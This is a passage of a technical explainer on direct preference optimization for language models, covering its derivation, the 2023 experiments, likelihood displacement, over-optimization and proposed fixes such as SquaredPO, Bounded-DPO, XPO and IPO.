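DPO saves considerable computation and memory over PPO because it needs only the policy and the reference policy. PPO also needs a reward model and a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. Liu and colleagues note that the critic adds computation and memory, and that newer reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO do without it. The recorded responses DPO trains on do not change, so a developer can compute the reference policy's probabilities once, before training starts.

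Rafailov and colleagues also use their formula to explain why PPO is often unstable. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward doesn't change the optimum, but without the subtraction the training signal can be very noisy. For instance, if the reward model scores all responses to a prompt highly, training raises the probability of whichever ones it happens to sample. PPO's critic learns to approximate β log Z(x), but it can be hard to train. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels.

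The sampling step was useful, though, because it lets PPO score fresh responses from the current policy and train on prompts for which nobody has collected comparisons. DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. According to the abstract of the published version, RLHF's constrained problem can be "optimized exactly with a single stage of policy training". That is correct about the optimum, since both methods reach π* given unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible network. With a finite set of comparisons, they can produce different policies, because a reward model and a policy may extrapolate differently from the same data.

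### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which were small by the standards of 2023. In the first task, the policy had to continue a film review from its opening words and make it positive. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, drew four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used a sentiment classifier to label the better one in each of the six possible pairs. The classifier also served as the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. They did 22 training runs in all, varying how far each method let the policy drift, and measured the policies every 100 steps.

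DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even versions of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. Those versions had the correct reward and the same objective, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain their lower reward. The exact solution earns the most reward possible at its divergence, so PPO must have stopped short of it. The PPO baselines were reasonable, as one was a standard public implementation and the other added normalised rewards and further tuning.

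The derivation does not fully explain DPO's success here either. The classifier always chose the higher-scoring continuation, whereas annotators who followed the Bradley-Terry model would sometimes choose the lower-scoring one. The labels contained the order of the scores but not the gaps between them, so DPO could not have recovered the classifier's score as its implicit reward.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts. All methods started from the same 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The human preference data came from an earlier project, whose annotators had judged the output of another, similar model. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO about 57 per cent, although the team had barely tuned DPO's β. DPO also did better than best-of-n.

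Both figures are for temperature 0, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. The derivation concerns the policy at temperature 1, where the model samples from its own probabilities. At temperature 0 a policy gives only one response to each prompt, so win rates there don't measure loss of variety, which the KL penalty is partly meant to prevent. PPO did much worse at high temperatures, where its win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's win rate fell less.

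GPT-4's choice between DPO and PPO summaries depended on the prompt. When asked simply to pick the better summary, GPT-4 chose DPO's (sampled at temperature 0.25) over PPO's (temperature 0) 47 per cent of the time. When the prompt also mentioned conciseness, it chose DPO's 54 per cent of the time, and the team used this second prompt for the main results. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time.

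These human judgements came from 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford computer science students and recent graduates. The team assigned two volunteers to each of 150 sampled pairs of summaries and obtained 272 usable judgements. Allowing for the two judgements per pair, a 95 per cent interval around the 58 per cent runs from roughly 51 to 65 per cent, so the evidence favours DPO, but not by a wide margin. The raters agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time and with GPT-4, under the second prompt, 67 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a stand-in for a human rater as another human.

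The team also tested both policies on news articles, without further training, to see whether DPO's advantage carried over to a different kind of text. Against the dataset's reference summaries, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons and PPO won 26 per cent at temperature 0. At temperature 0.25, they won 31 and 23 per cent. The gap between them was wider than on Reddit posts, even though PPO had trained on additional Reddit prompts that DPO had not used.

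The third task, single-turn dialogue, used a public set of 170,000 conversations in which annotators had marked the better of two final replies. The model that generated the replies was unknown, so the team had no reference policy. They made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen replies. GPT-4 rated DPO's replies above the dataset's chosen ones more often than not, and DPO matched or beat best-of-128, which needs 128 samples for each reply.

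The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. The team tried someone else's public model, trained with PPO on the same conversations, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute, reasoning that it optimises the same reward. The dialogue result therefore shows that DPO can match best-of-128, which takes a lot of compute to run, but it gives little evidence about whether DPO is better than well-run PPO. A later section covers newer comparisons with PPO.

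GPT-4 was not a reliable judge of facts in this task. In one example from the paper, a user asks for the sum of 7 and 2. DPO's policy correctly answered 9 but then rambled about an invented method for memorising numbers, while the dataset's chosen reply was 11. GPT-4 preferred 11 and called it accurate. DPO's win rate declined slightly late in training. The team asked whether this was a form of over-optimization but did not investigate further.

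### What the derivation takes for granted

The steps from the KL-regularized objective to the DPO loss, and to the claim that minimising it yields the optimal policy, rely on these assumptions:

1. Annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a single true reward behind all their choices. This is the only reason for the logistic function in the loss.

2. The policy can be any distribution over responses. As noted earlier, a real network cannot represent every distribution. Theorem 1 also needs the reference policy to give every response a positive probability.

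3. The comparisons cover every response that the policy could give. If annotators in the three-response example only ever compared A with B, the loss would set the gap between those two and leave C's probability open. A policy that gives C 1 per cent and one that gives it 90 per cent could have exactly the same loss. For real text, nearly every possible response is in C's position, and the policy's behaviour on it depends on how the network generalises.

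4. The responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Z(x) cancels wherever the pairs come from, but with limited data the policy learns mainly about the recorded responses, while the loss measures drift from the reference policy. The dialogue experiment met this assumption only approximately, by fine-tuning a reference policy on the chosen replies, and the summarisation experiment did so by using comparisons from a similar model.

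5. Training reaches the minimum of the loss. Only there do the implicit rewards match the annotators' choices as closely as the network allows. A policy from an earlier step is optimal for its own implicit reward, but that reward is not yet the one that the comparisons support.

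## What direct preference optimization does when its assumptions fail

In the three-response example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 1. Suppose annotators compare only A with B and choose B 73 per cent of the time. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) then reaches its minimum at any policy that makes B 1.36 times as likely as A, because the loss has no term for C. Two such policies are (0.38, 0.52, 0.10), which leaves the probability of C unchanged, and, after rounding, (0.04, 0.06, 0.90), which raises it to 90 per cent.

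The KL-regularized objective does distinguish them. The divergence from the reference policy is 0.11 for the policy that leaves C alone and 1.77 for the one that favours it. PPO estimates the penalty from the policy's own responses, so under the policy that favours C it would sample C most of the time and deduct log 9, about 2.2 points, each time. DPO computes density ratios only for the recorded responses, which do not include C.

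### Responses that nobody rated

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalizes drift only on the rated responses. Substituting that objective's solution into the Bradley-Terry model gives the same loss.

No developer would choose this second objective, because it does not penalize moving probability to unrated responses. If C's reward is 1, the same as B's, the objective's solution is (0.08, 0.11, 0.81). B is still 1.36 times as likely as A, but its probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.11. Pipano and colleagues prove more generally that if some unrated response scores at least as well as the rated ones, every rated response, including those annotators chose, falls to at most 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its reference probability.

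These results describe the solutions the loss permits, but a trained network may behave differently. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse optimal solutions and not training dynamics. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise a similar objection to earlier work in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Song and colleagues had constructed an implicit reward that is close to the true one but belongs to a policy far from the reference, and Gopalan and colleagues say it is unclear whether DPO could ever output that reward.

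Song and colleagues also proposed a remedy, described in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the recorded comparisons but adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled samples of the current policy. In the example, these samples would show the drift towards C at once, but not whether C is a good answer.

### Data from another model, and networks that cannot fit the reward

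In theory, it doesn't matter which model wrote the recorded responses, because the source of the data affects only how often each pair appears. If the data cover all the responses and the network can represent any distribution, every mixture of pairs leads to the same optimum, given enough comparisons.

Those frequencies matter when the network is too limited to match the process that generated the data, which statisticians call misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then fits the closest reward function that the network can express. Closeness here is the gap between true and predicted preference probabilities for each pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs in the data. A different mix of comparisons can therefore produce a different reward function, even with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

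Their example has three responses (best, middling and worst) with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The responses have weights e^(−θ), e^θ and 1 respectively, and the reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Raising the probability of the middling response therefore always lowers that of the best one. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middling and worst responses. Annotators prefer the middling one 73 per cent of the time, and matching that rate at β = 1 requires θ = 1.

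| Policy at β = 1 | θ | Best | Middling | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only middling against worst | 1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Optimum of the KL-regularized objective | −0.99 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes the best response much less likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. With balanced data, it moves the policy in the right direction but stops well short of the best one that the single parameter allows. The failure therefore requires both a restricted network and lopsided data. A language model has billions of parameters, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that it has far more possible responses than parameters, so it can rarely express a true reward exactly.

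Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, where they say the average reward can never fall below the reference policy's. That guarantee assumes that RLHF optimises the true reward exactly. With a learned reward model, the average true reward can fall too, as the first section showed.

Their fix, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss to absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot express. It restricts these variables to directions that would not change the RLHF solution when β is large. In the example, once the data include all three pairs, the extra variables account for the mismatch and θ settles at −1/(2β), the value RLHF approaches for large β. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO consistently outperforms DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

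### Stopping before the minimum

The previous section showed that DPO's gradient vanishes when the predicted share of annotators who prefer a response matches the true share. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the recorded share is 100 per cent for the preferred response. No finite gap in implicit reward predicts 100 per cent, so if the network is flexible enough to fit every pair, the loss can always fall further. In that case, every training run stops before reaching the minimum, and the final model depends on the path training took.

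Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that a policy can lower its loss by driving the probability of the rejected response towards zero, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, with β = 1. The loss starts at 0.69. A policy that moves to 0.9 and 0.05, as a developer would hope, has a loss of 0.20. A policy that moves to 0.04 and 0.0001 has a loss of 0.01, although it has cut the chosen response's probability tenfold and placed 96 per cent of its probability on responses outside the pair.

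Training takes this kind of route because the same parameters produce both responses. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A DPO step on one pair moves along g_w − g_l, so the log probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

If the two gradients point in similar directions and g_l is longer, this quantity is negative and the chosen response becomes less likely. The gap between the two responses still widens because the rejected one falls faster.

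Similar pairs are common in practice. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured g_w·g_l for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset of different models' answers to the same prompts. The product was positive for 71.4 per cent of the test pairs. In one example they print, the chosen and rejected answers are both the single word "Female."

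### One prompt and one token

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where chosen responses become less probable although the loss falls. Displacement is not necessarily a failure, because even the exact optimum can lower the probability of a response that wins its comparison, as it does with B at β = 0.5 in the three-response example. The paper calls displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

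Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples, long responses, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed as many of these factors as they could. They took prompts that state an opinion and ask the model whether it agrees, fine-tuned each model to answer with the chosen token, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

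| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, another spelling of no |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, other spellings of no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of yes |
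| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other spellings of sure |

The largest fall in Llama-3-8B was benign, because the probability went to versions of "yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. In the damaging cases, the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. When the team trained OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never", the models became more likely to answer "Yes". Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, and with identity preference optimization, a related loss covered in the next section.

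### How similar answers push probability elsewhere

A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, an unembedding W. The token's score (logit) is the inner product W·h, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, which increases the scores of tokens whose unembeddings point that way the most.

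A made-up example with two numbers per token, where the first number measures how affirmative the token is, shows how this can favour "Yes". Suppose No = (−1, 0.5), Never = (−1.5, 0) and Yes = (1, 0.5). The difference between No and Never is (0.5, 0.5), which points towards agreement because Never is the more negative word. The inner products of this difference with No, Never and Yes are −0.25, −0.75 and 0.75. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.90 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.05 for Yes, moving h by four times the difference changes them to 0.25, 0.002 and 0.75. No is now 133 times as likely as Never, up from 18 times, and the loss at β = 1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, but the model now usually outputs Yes.

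Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log probability tends to fall faster the more its unembedding resembles the rejected token's, and the more the other likely tokens' unembeddings align with the difference. For longer responses the hidden embeddings of the two responses matter as well. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces just before each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The team defines the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

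CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

Apart from the sign, this has the same form as the gradient expression above, with embeddings in place of gradients. A high score means the two responses are hard for the model to separate, and it predicts a larger fall. The score simplifies the theorem, in which each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in real models and set them all to 1.

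They tested the score on two preference datasets. For each model they ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly, and chosen responses gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Two other similarity measures, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and a comparison of only the final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

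### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts.

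After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. This was the No-over-Never problem with whole sentences. The models had learned to prefer one refusal to another, but probability had also moved from refusals to compliance.

Discarding similar pairs was the best remedy they tested. They divided the CHES score's terms by response length, because a long rejected response otherwise scores high for its length alone, and kept the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

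The team also trained on responses written by a range of other models and labelled by people. Chosen responses became more likely, and refusal rates did not fall. The harm came from the pairs that the models had written themselves. In this case, using distinct responses mattered more than matching the reference policy.

Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, and they do not claim that it usually fails this way. They suggest that displacement may often be harmless when many answers are acceptable. In mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. This fits earlier reports that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. Filtering out 85 to 95 per cent of the data is a drastic remedy, and they left its effect on general helpfulness for future work.

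### Squeezing as a rival explanation

Ren and Sutherland (2024) suggested a different cause of displacement, which Razin and colleagues discuss in an appendix. They showed that when a training step lowers a rejected response's probability, the lost probability goes mainly to responses that are already likely, which they called the squeezing effect. Their analysis used a linear model with one-token responses, in which the prompt's hidden embedding stays fixed and only the unembeddings change.

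Razin and colleagues reply that displacement cannot happen in that model. A DPO step there changes only two logits, raising the chosen token's by some amount δ and lowering the rejected token's by the same amount. The log probability of the chosen token changes by approximately

δ(1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)),

which is never negative. The push down on the rejected token does squeeze probability into likely tokens, but the push up on the chosen one more than makes up for it. Something else has to change before the chosen token can fall, and in their theory it is the hidden embedding.

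This shows that squeezing alone is not enough, but squeezing may still contribute in a real network, where both kinds of embedding change. The theory of Razin and colleagues is also simplified. It treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, although a real network computes them all with shared weights, and it describes the direction of change at one moment, not over a whole training run. The better evidence for their account is that the score they derived from it identified the harmful pairs.

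### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO's implicit reward is still a proxy learned from limited data, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. A policy can keep fitting the preference pairs while its responses get worse. Rafailov and colleagues studied this form of over-optimization in 2024.

Pipano and colleagues trained a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on comparisons of Reddit summaries and asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's summaries with the original model's. SquaredPO is their modification of DPO.

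| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

One pass of DPO gained at most a couple of points, and four passes made the summaries much worse than the starting model's. The team also tracked each chosen response in the training data. Of those that lost probability during the first pass, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three. This is what one would expect if the loss does not penalise drift towards unrated responses.

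### Repairs to the loss

Most repairs add a term to the loss or change how it treats the rejected response. The table applies four of them to the earlier example, with β set to 1. The reference policy gives the chosen and rejected responses probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the hoped-for policy gives them 0.9 and 0.05, and the displaced policy gives them 0.04 and 0.0001. Training favours the policy with the lower loss.

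| Loss | Start | Hoped-for policy | Displaced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| DPO plus a supervised term (weight 1) | 1.61 | 0.31 | 3.23 |
| DPO-Positive (penalty weight 1) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DPO-Shift (factor 0.75) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Bounded-DPO (mixture weight 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.79 |

The supervised term, −α log π(y_w|x), is the ordinary loss for imitating the chosen response, and in this example it reverses the ranking. Cho and colleagues object that it can dominate the DPO term. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, and the ratio grows as the DPO term weakens. In their analysis, α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, and α = 10 moved the policy far from the reference.

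DPO-Positive penalises a chosen response only when its probability falls below the reference model's. The penalty raises the displaced policy's loss but leaves it below that of the hoped-for policy. A heavier penalty would reverse the order of the two losses, but lowering the rejected response's probability further would restore it, because the logarithm of that probability has no lower limit.

In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which weakens the training pressure against that response. Using the gradient products they had measured, they show that a DPO-Shift step generally leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step does, but also tends to reduce the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. They therefore recommend a factor close to 1, and report better results than DPO on a standard test of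 conversation. DPO-Shift slows displacement, but as the table shows, the displaced policy still has the lowest loss.

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with λπ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x), where λ is between 0 and 1. This mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so training can gain only a limited amount by suppressing the rejected response. For a dataset with a single pair, they prove that the chosen response's probability never falls below (1 − λ) times its reference value if the loss decreases at every step. In the example that floor is 0.2. With a single pair, the loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1. This rules out displacement, but it gives up the variety that the KL penalty protects.

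### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty. The KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, which average f(t) over the reference policy's responses, where t is the density ratio and f is a function with f(1) = 0. For KL, f(t) = t log t. Using a different f changes the implicit reward from β log t to β f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. Earlier work required f to be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Pipano and colleagues show that, for smooth f, the substitution behind DPO works whenever f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. This condition ensures that the optimal policy gives every response some probability.

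The limit of 37 per cent arises because t log t has its minimum at t = 1/e. If the penalty covers only rated responses, reducing their probabilities to that level lowers the penalty. The team therefore looks for functions with a minimum at t = 1 or above, and chooses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is not convex. With this function, in the three-response example where C's reward equals B's, the objective that penalises only rated responses leaves B at 0.30 instead of cutting it to 0.11.

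The resulting method is SquaredPO. Its loss is the DPO loss with β divided by each response's density ratio, so a chosen response that has lost half its probability gets twice the penalty weight. Chosen responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO. Of those whose probability fell during the first pass, 4.21 per cent kept falling in every later pass, compared with 99.63 per cent under DPO.

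SquaredPO resisted over-optimization, but its steady win rate in the table above shows little improvement on the starting model, since an unchanged model would score 50 per cent. After one pass it scored about the same as DPO on two general benchmarks, although the team used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. The team says that its condition on f is necessary to prevent displacement but has not been proven sufficient. A later section covers the chi-squared penalty, another f-divergence, proposed for a different reason.

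### Learning from similar pairs without a loss

Filtering discards pairs that may still contain useful information. Chen and colleagues' method, ComPO, keeps these pairs but uses them differently. It makes small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines many of these yes-or-no results to estimate a direction that does both, then moves the weights in that direction. A change that makes both responses less likely fails the check, so displacement no longer counts as an improvement.

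Chen and colleagues use this procedure only for pairs that the model cannot easily separate, and standard methods such as DPO for the rest. A newer version also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy, estimates its KL divergence from the reference policy, and adjusts the step size. They report better win rates, adjusted for response length, on several families of open models. Their proof of convergence assumes that the yes-or-no answers are consistent with some underlying objective, but nobody specifies that objective, so there is no formula for the policy that the method approaches on these pairs.

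### Collecting fresh comparisons

The most direct way to address missing coverage is to collect more comparisons during training. In online DPO, the current policy writes two responses, an annotator or a stronger model picks the better one, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. If the policy drifts towards C, it will soon produce C, and the annotator will rate it.

This corrects bad drift, but it may never find a good response that the policy rarely produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* for a problem with two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which online DPO has a substantial chance of staying at least 0.125 below the best value of the objective for ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 32 rounds at β = 0.03 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The reference policy gives the better response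 a very small probability, so online DPO is unlikely to sample it for comparison.

XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, adds a term to the online DPO loss that rewards the policy for lowering the probability of responses already drawn from the reference policy. This shifts probability to responses that nobody has rated. The same shift does harm when the data are fixed, but it helps here because the policy soon produces some of those responses, and new labels indicate whether they are good. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO reaches a near-optimal policy with a manageable number of comparisons, even when the reference policy covers good responses poorly. In a small preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of online DPO with significantly fewer comparisons.

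### What remains of the derivation

These failures are consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' claim about where the optimum lies. When the assumptions listed in the previous section hold, the DPO loss has a single minimum at the reward-tilted distribution. With a limited network, the minimum can move to a policy that depends on which pairs the developer collected. The derivation also does not cover the path training takes towards the minimum, which largely determines the final policy when each pair has one label and training makes only a few passes through the data.

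The repairs also differ in how much of the derivation they keep. AuxDPO is meant to reach the original optimum, while SquaredPO has an exact solution for a different penalty. Adding a supervised term or bounding the rejected-response term moves the minimum, so a developer can no longer justify the trained policy as the optimum of the KL-regularized objective.

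## Preference training without a single reward score

Most of the repairs in the previous section keep the Bradley-Terry model's logistic function in the loss. Two methods came from examining that model more closely. Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses how the logistic loss behaves when all the labels for a pair agree. Nash learning from human feedback handles groups of annotators whose preferences no set of scores can reproduce.

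### Unanimous labels switch off the penalty

For a recorded pair, write h for the gap between the two log density ratios:

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βh). As the previous section showed, no finite gap h minimises this loss when all the labels agree, and β only changes how fast the loss falls as h grows. The predicted agreement reaches 99 per cent at a gap of 46 when β = 0.1, 4.6 when β = 1 and 0.46 when β = 10. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, concluded that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more one-sided. With unanimous preferences, the optimal policy never gives the rejected response, whatever β is.

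People rarely all prefer the same response, but collecting one label per pair, as is usual, makes every preference look unanimous. Collecting three labels per pair only partly solves this. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response, all three labels will still agree 52 per cent of the time.

Reward models train on the same labels, and their optimal scores are infinite too. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem because developers regularize the reward model, which therefore underfits and gives finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, though they acknowledge that stopping training early also limits the problem.

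### From log odds to win probability

To find a replacement, Azar and colleagues wrote down a family of objectives:

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β KL(π || π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from the policy μ that produced the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. But log odds have no upper limit, so a certain win has an infinite reward. Raising a win probability from 98 to 99 per cent adds about as much reward as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent.

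IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so the policy maximises its probability of beating a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. The exact solution from the first section still applies, with the average win rate g(y) of response y against μ in place of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

At this optimum, the gap h between any two responses y and y′ equals (g(y) − g(y′))/β. IPO fits the policy to this equation by least squares. The function g is unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that g(y) − g(y′) can be replaced with a single label, 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise, without changing which policy minimizes the loss. The proof requires y and y′ to be independent draws from μ, so that each response is compared with random others and its labels average to its win rate.

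Each recorded pair counts twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the target for h is 1/β, and with the rejected response first, it is 0. Adding the two squared errors gives, up to a constant and a factor of 2,

(h − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. If annotators unanimously prefer one response in a pair, the loss is lowest when the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are e⁵, or about 148, times what they were under the reference policy. Raising the odds further increases the loss. If only 75 per cent of annotators prefer one response, their labels pull h towards 5 and the other labels pull it towards −5, so h settles at 2.5.

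| Share preferring one response | IPO gap at β = 0.1 | DPO gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 11 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 46 |
| 100% | 5 | infinite |

The two columns are on different scales, because IPO's rewards are win rates between 0 and 1 and Bradley-Terry scores can be any size. The important point is that the IPO gap has a ceiling set by β.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on policies with only three or four possible responses. In one test, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three responses, and the comparisons formed a consistent ranking. DPO learned to always give the top response at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. Its exact solution gives the top response 45 per cent of the probability at β = 1 and 96 per cent at β = 0.1. In another test, one response never won a comparison, and DPO drove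 its probability to zero regardless of β. Azar and colleagues consider this case common in real data, where most responses appear only once or not at all. They left tests on language models for future work.

### What the squared loss does not repair

IPO shares DPO's problems with unrated responses and likelihood displacement. Unlike DPO, it also relies on a proof that a single label is enough, which fails if the two responses are not independent draws from one distribution. Developers often choose pairs because the responses differ, which breaks this condition.

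The ceiling also means that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one. IPO cuts that ratio by a factor of 148 (5 nats) and stops, so the rejected response is still about 7 times as likely. A working KL penalty should behave this way, but the 5-nat target covers the whole response, and the log probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by more than that.

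There is little evidence that IPO improves current language models. In *POPI* (2025), one model summarises each user's preferences in words and another uses the summary to answer. Training this system with IPO worked about as well as with DPO. This is only one setup, but the similar result is plausible because most DPO runs stop long before any gap approaches infinity.

IPO also keeps a single score for each response. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that IPO solves the usual RLHF problem with the average win rate as the reward. This is a limitation when annotators disagree in ways that one score per response cannot represent.

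### Preferences that no scores can fit

Suppose three annotators rank three summaries from best to worst as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Each ranking is consistent, but a two-thirds majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue for a model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one people prefer.

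It is harder to say how often such cycles occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a lower bound on the chance of a majority cycle among the responses when annotators' rankings are random draws. For a fixed number of annotators, that chance approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. The bound is weak for small sets of responses. With three annotators and all rankings equally likely, it reaches 50 per cent only at about 450 responses. Real annotators share many standards, so their cycles should be rarer than under random rankings.

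A Bradley-Terry fit can fail to rank the majority winner first even when majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 51 per cent of people rank A over B over C, and 49 per cent rank B over C over A. A wins a majority vote against either B or C by 51 to 49. But if the data contain each pair equally often, the fit ranks B first, with scores of 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
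|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets the individual predictions wrong but matches each response's average win rate. In both the data and the fit, A wins an average of 51 per cent of comparisons against the other two responses, B wins 74.5 per cent and C wins 24.5 per cent. Munos and colleagues prove that these averages always match when both responses in each pair come from the same distribution. The fit therefore ranks responses by average win rate, and so does IPO.

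The result depends on how often each response is sampled. In this example, A comes first if C makes up less than 2 per cent of the sampled responses, and B comes first if C makes up more, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Munos and colleagues give this dependence as a reason to prefer a pairwise model, which in principle learns the same probabilities from any mix of pairs.

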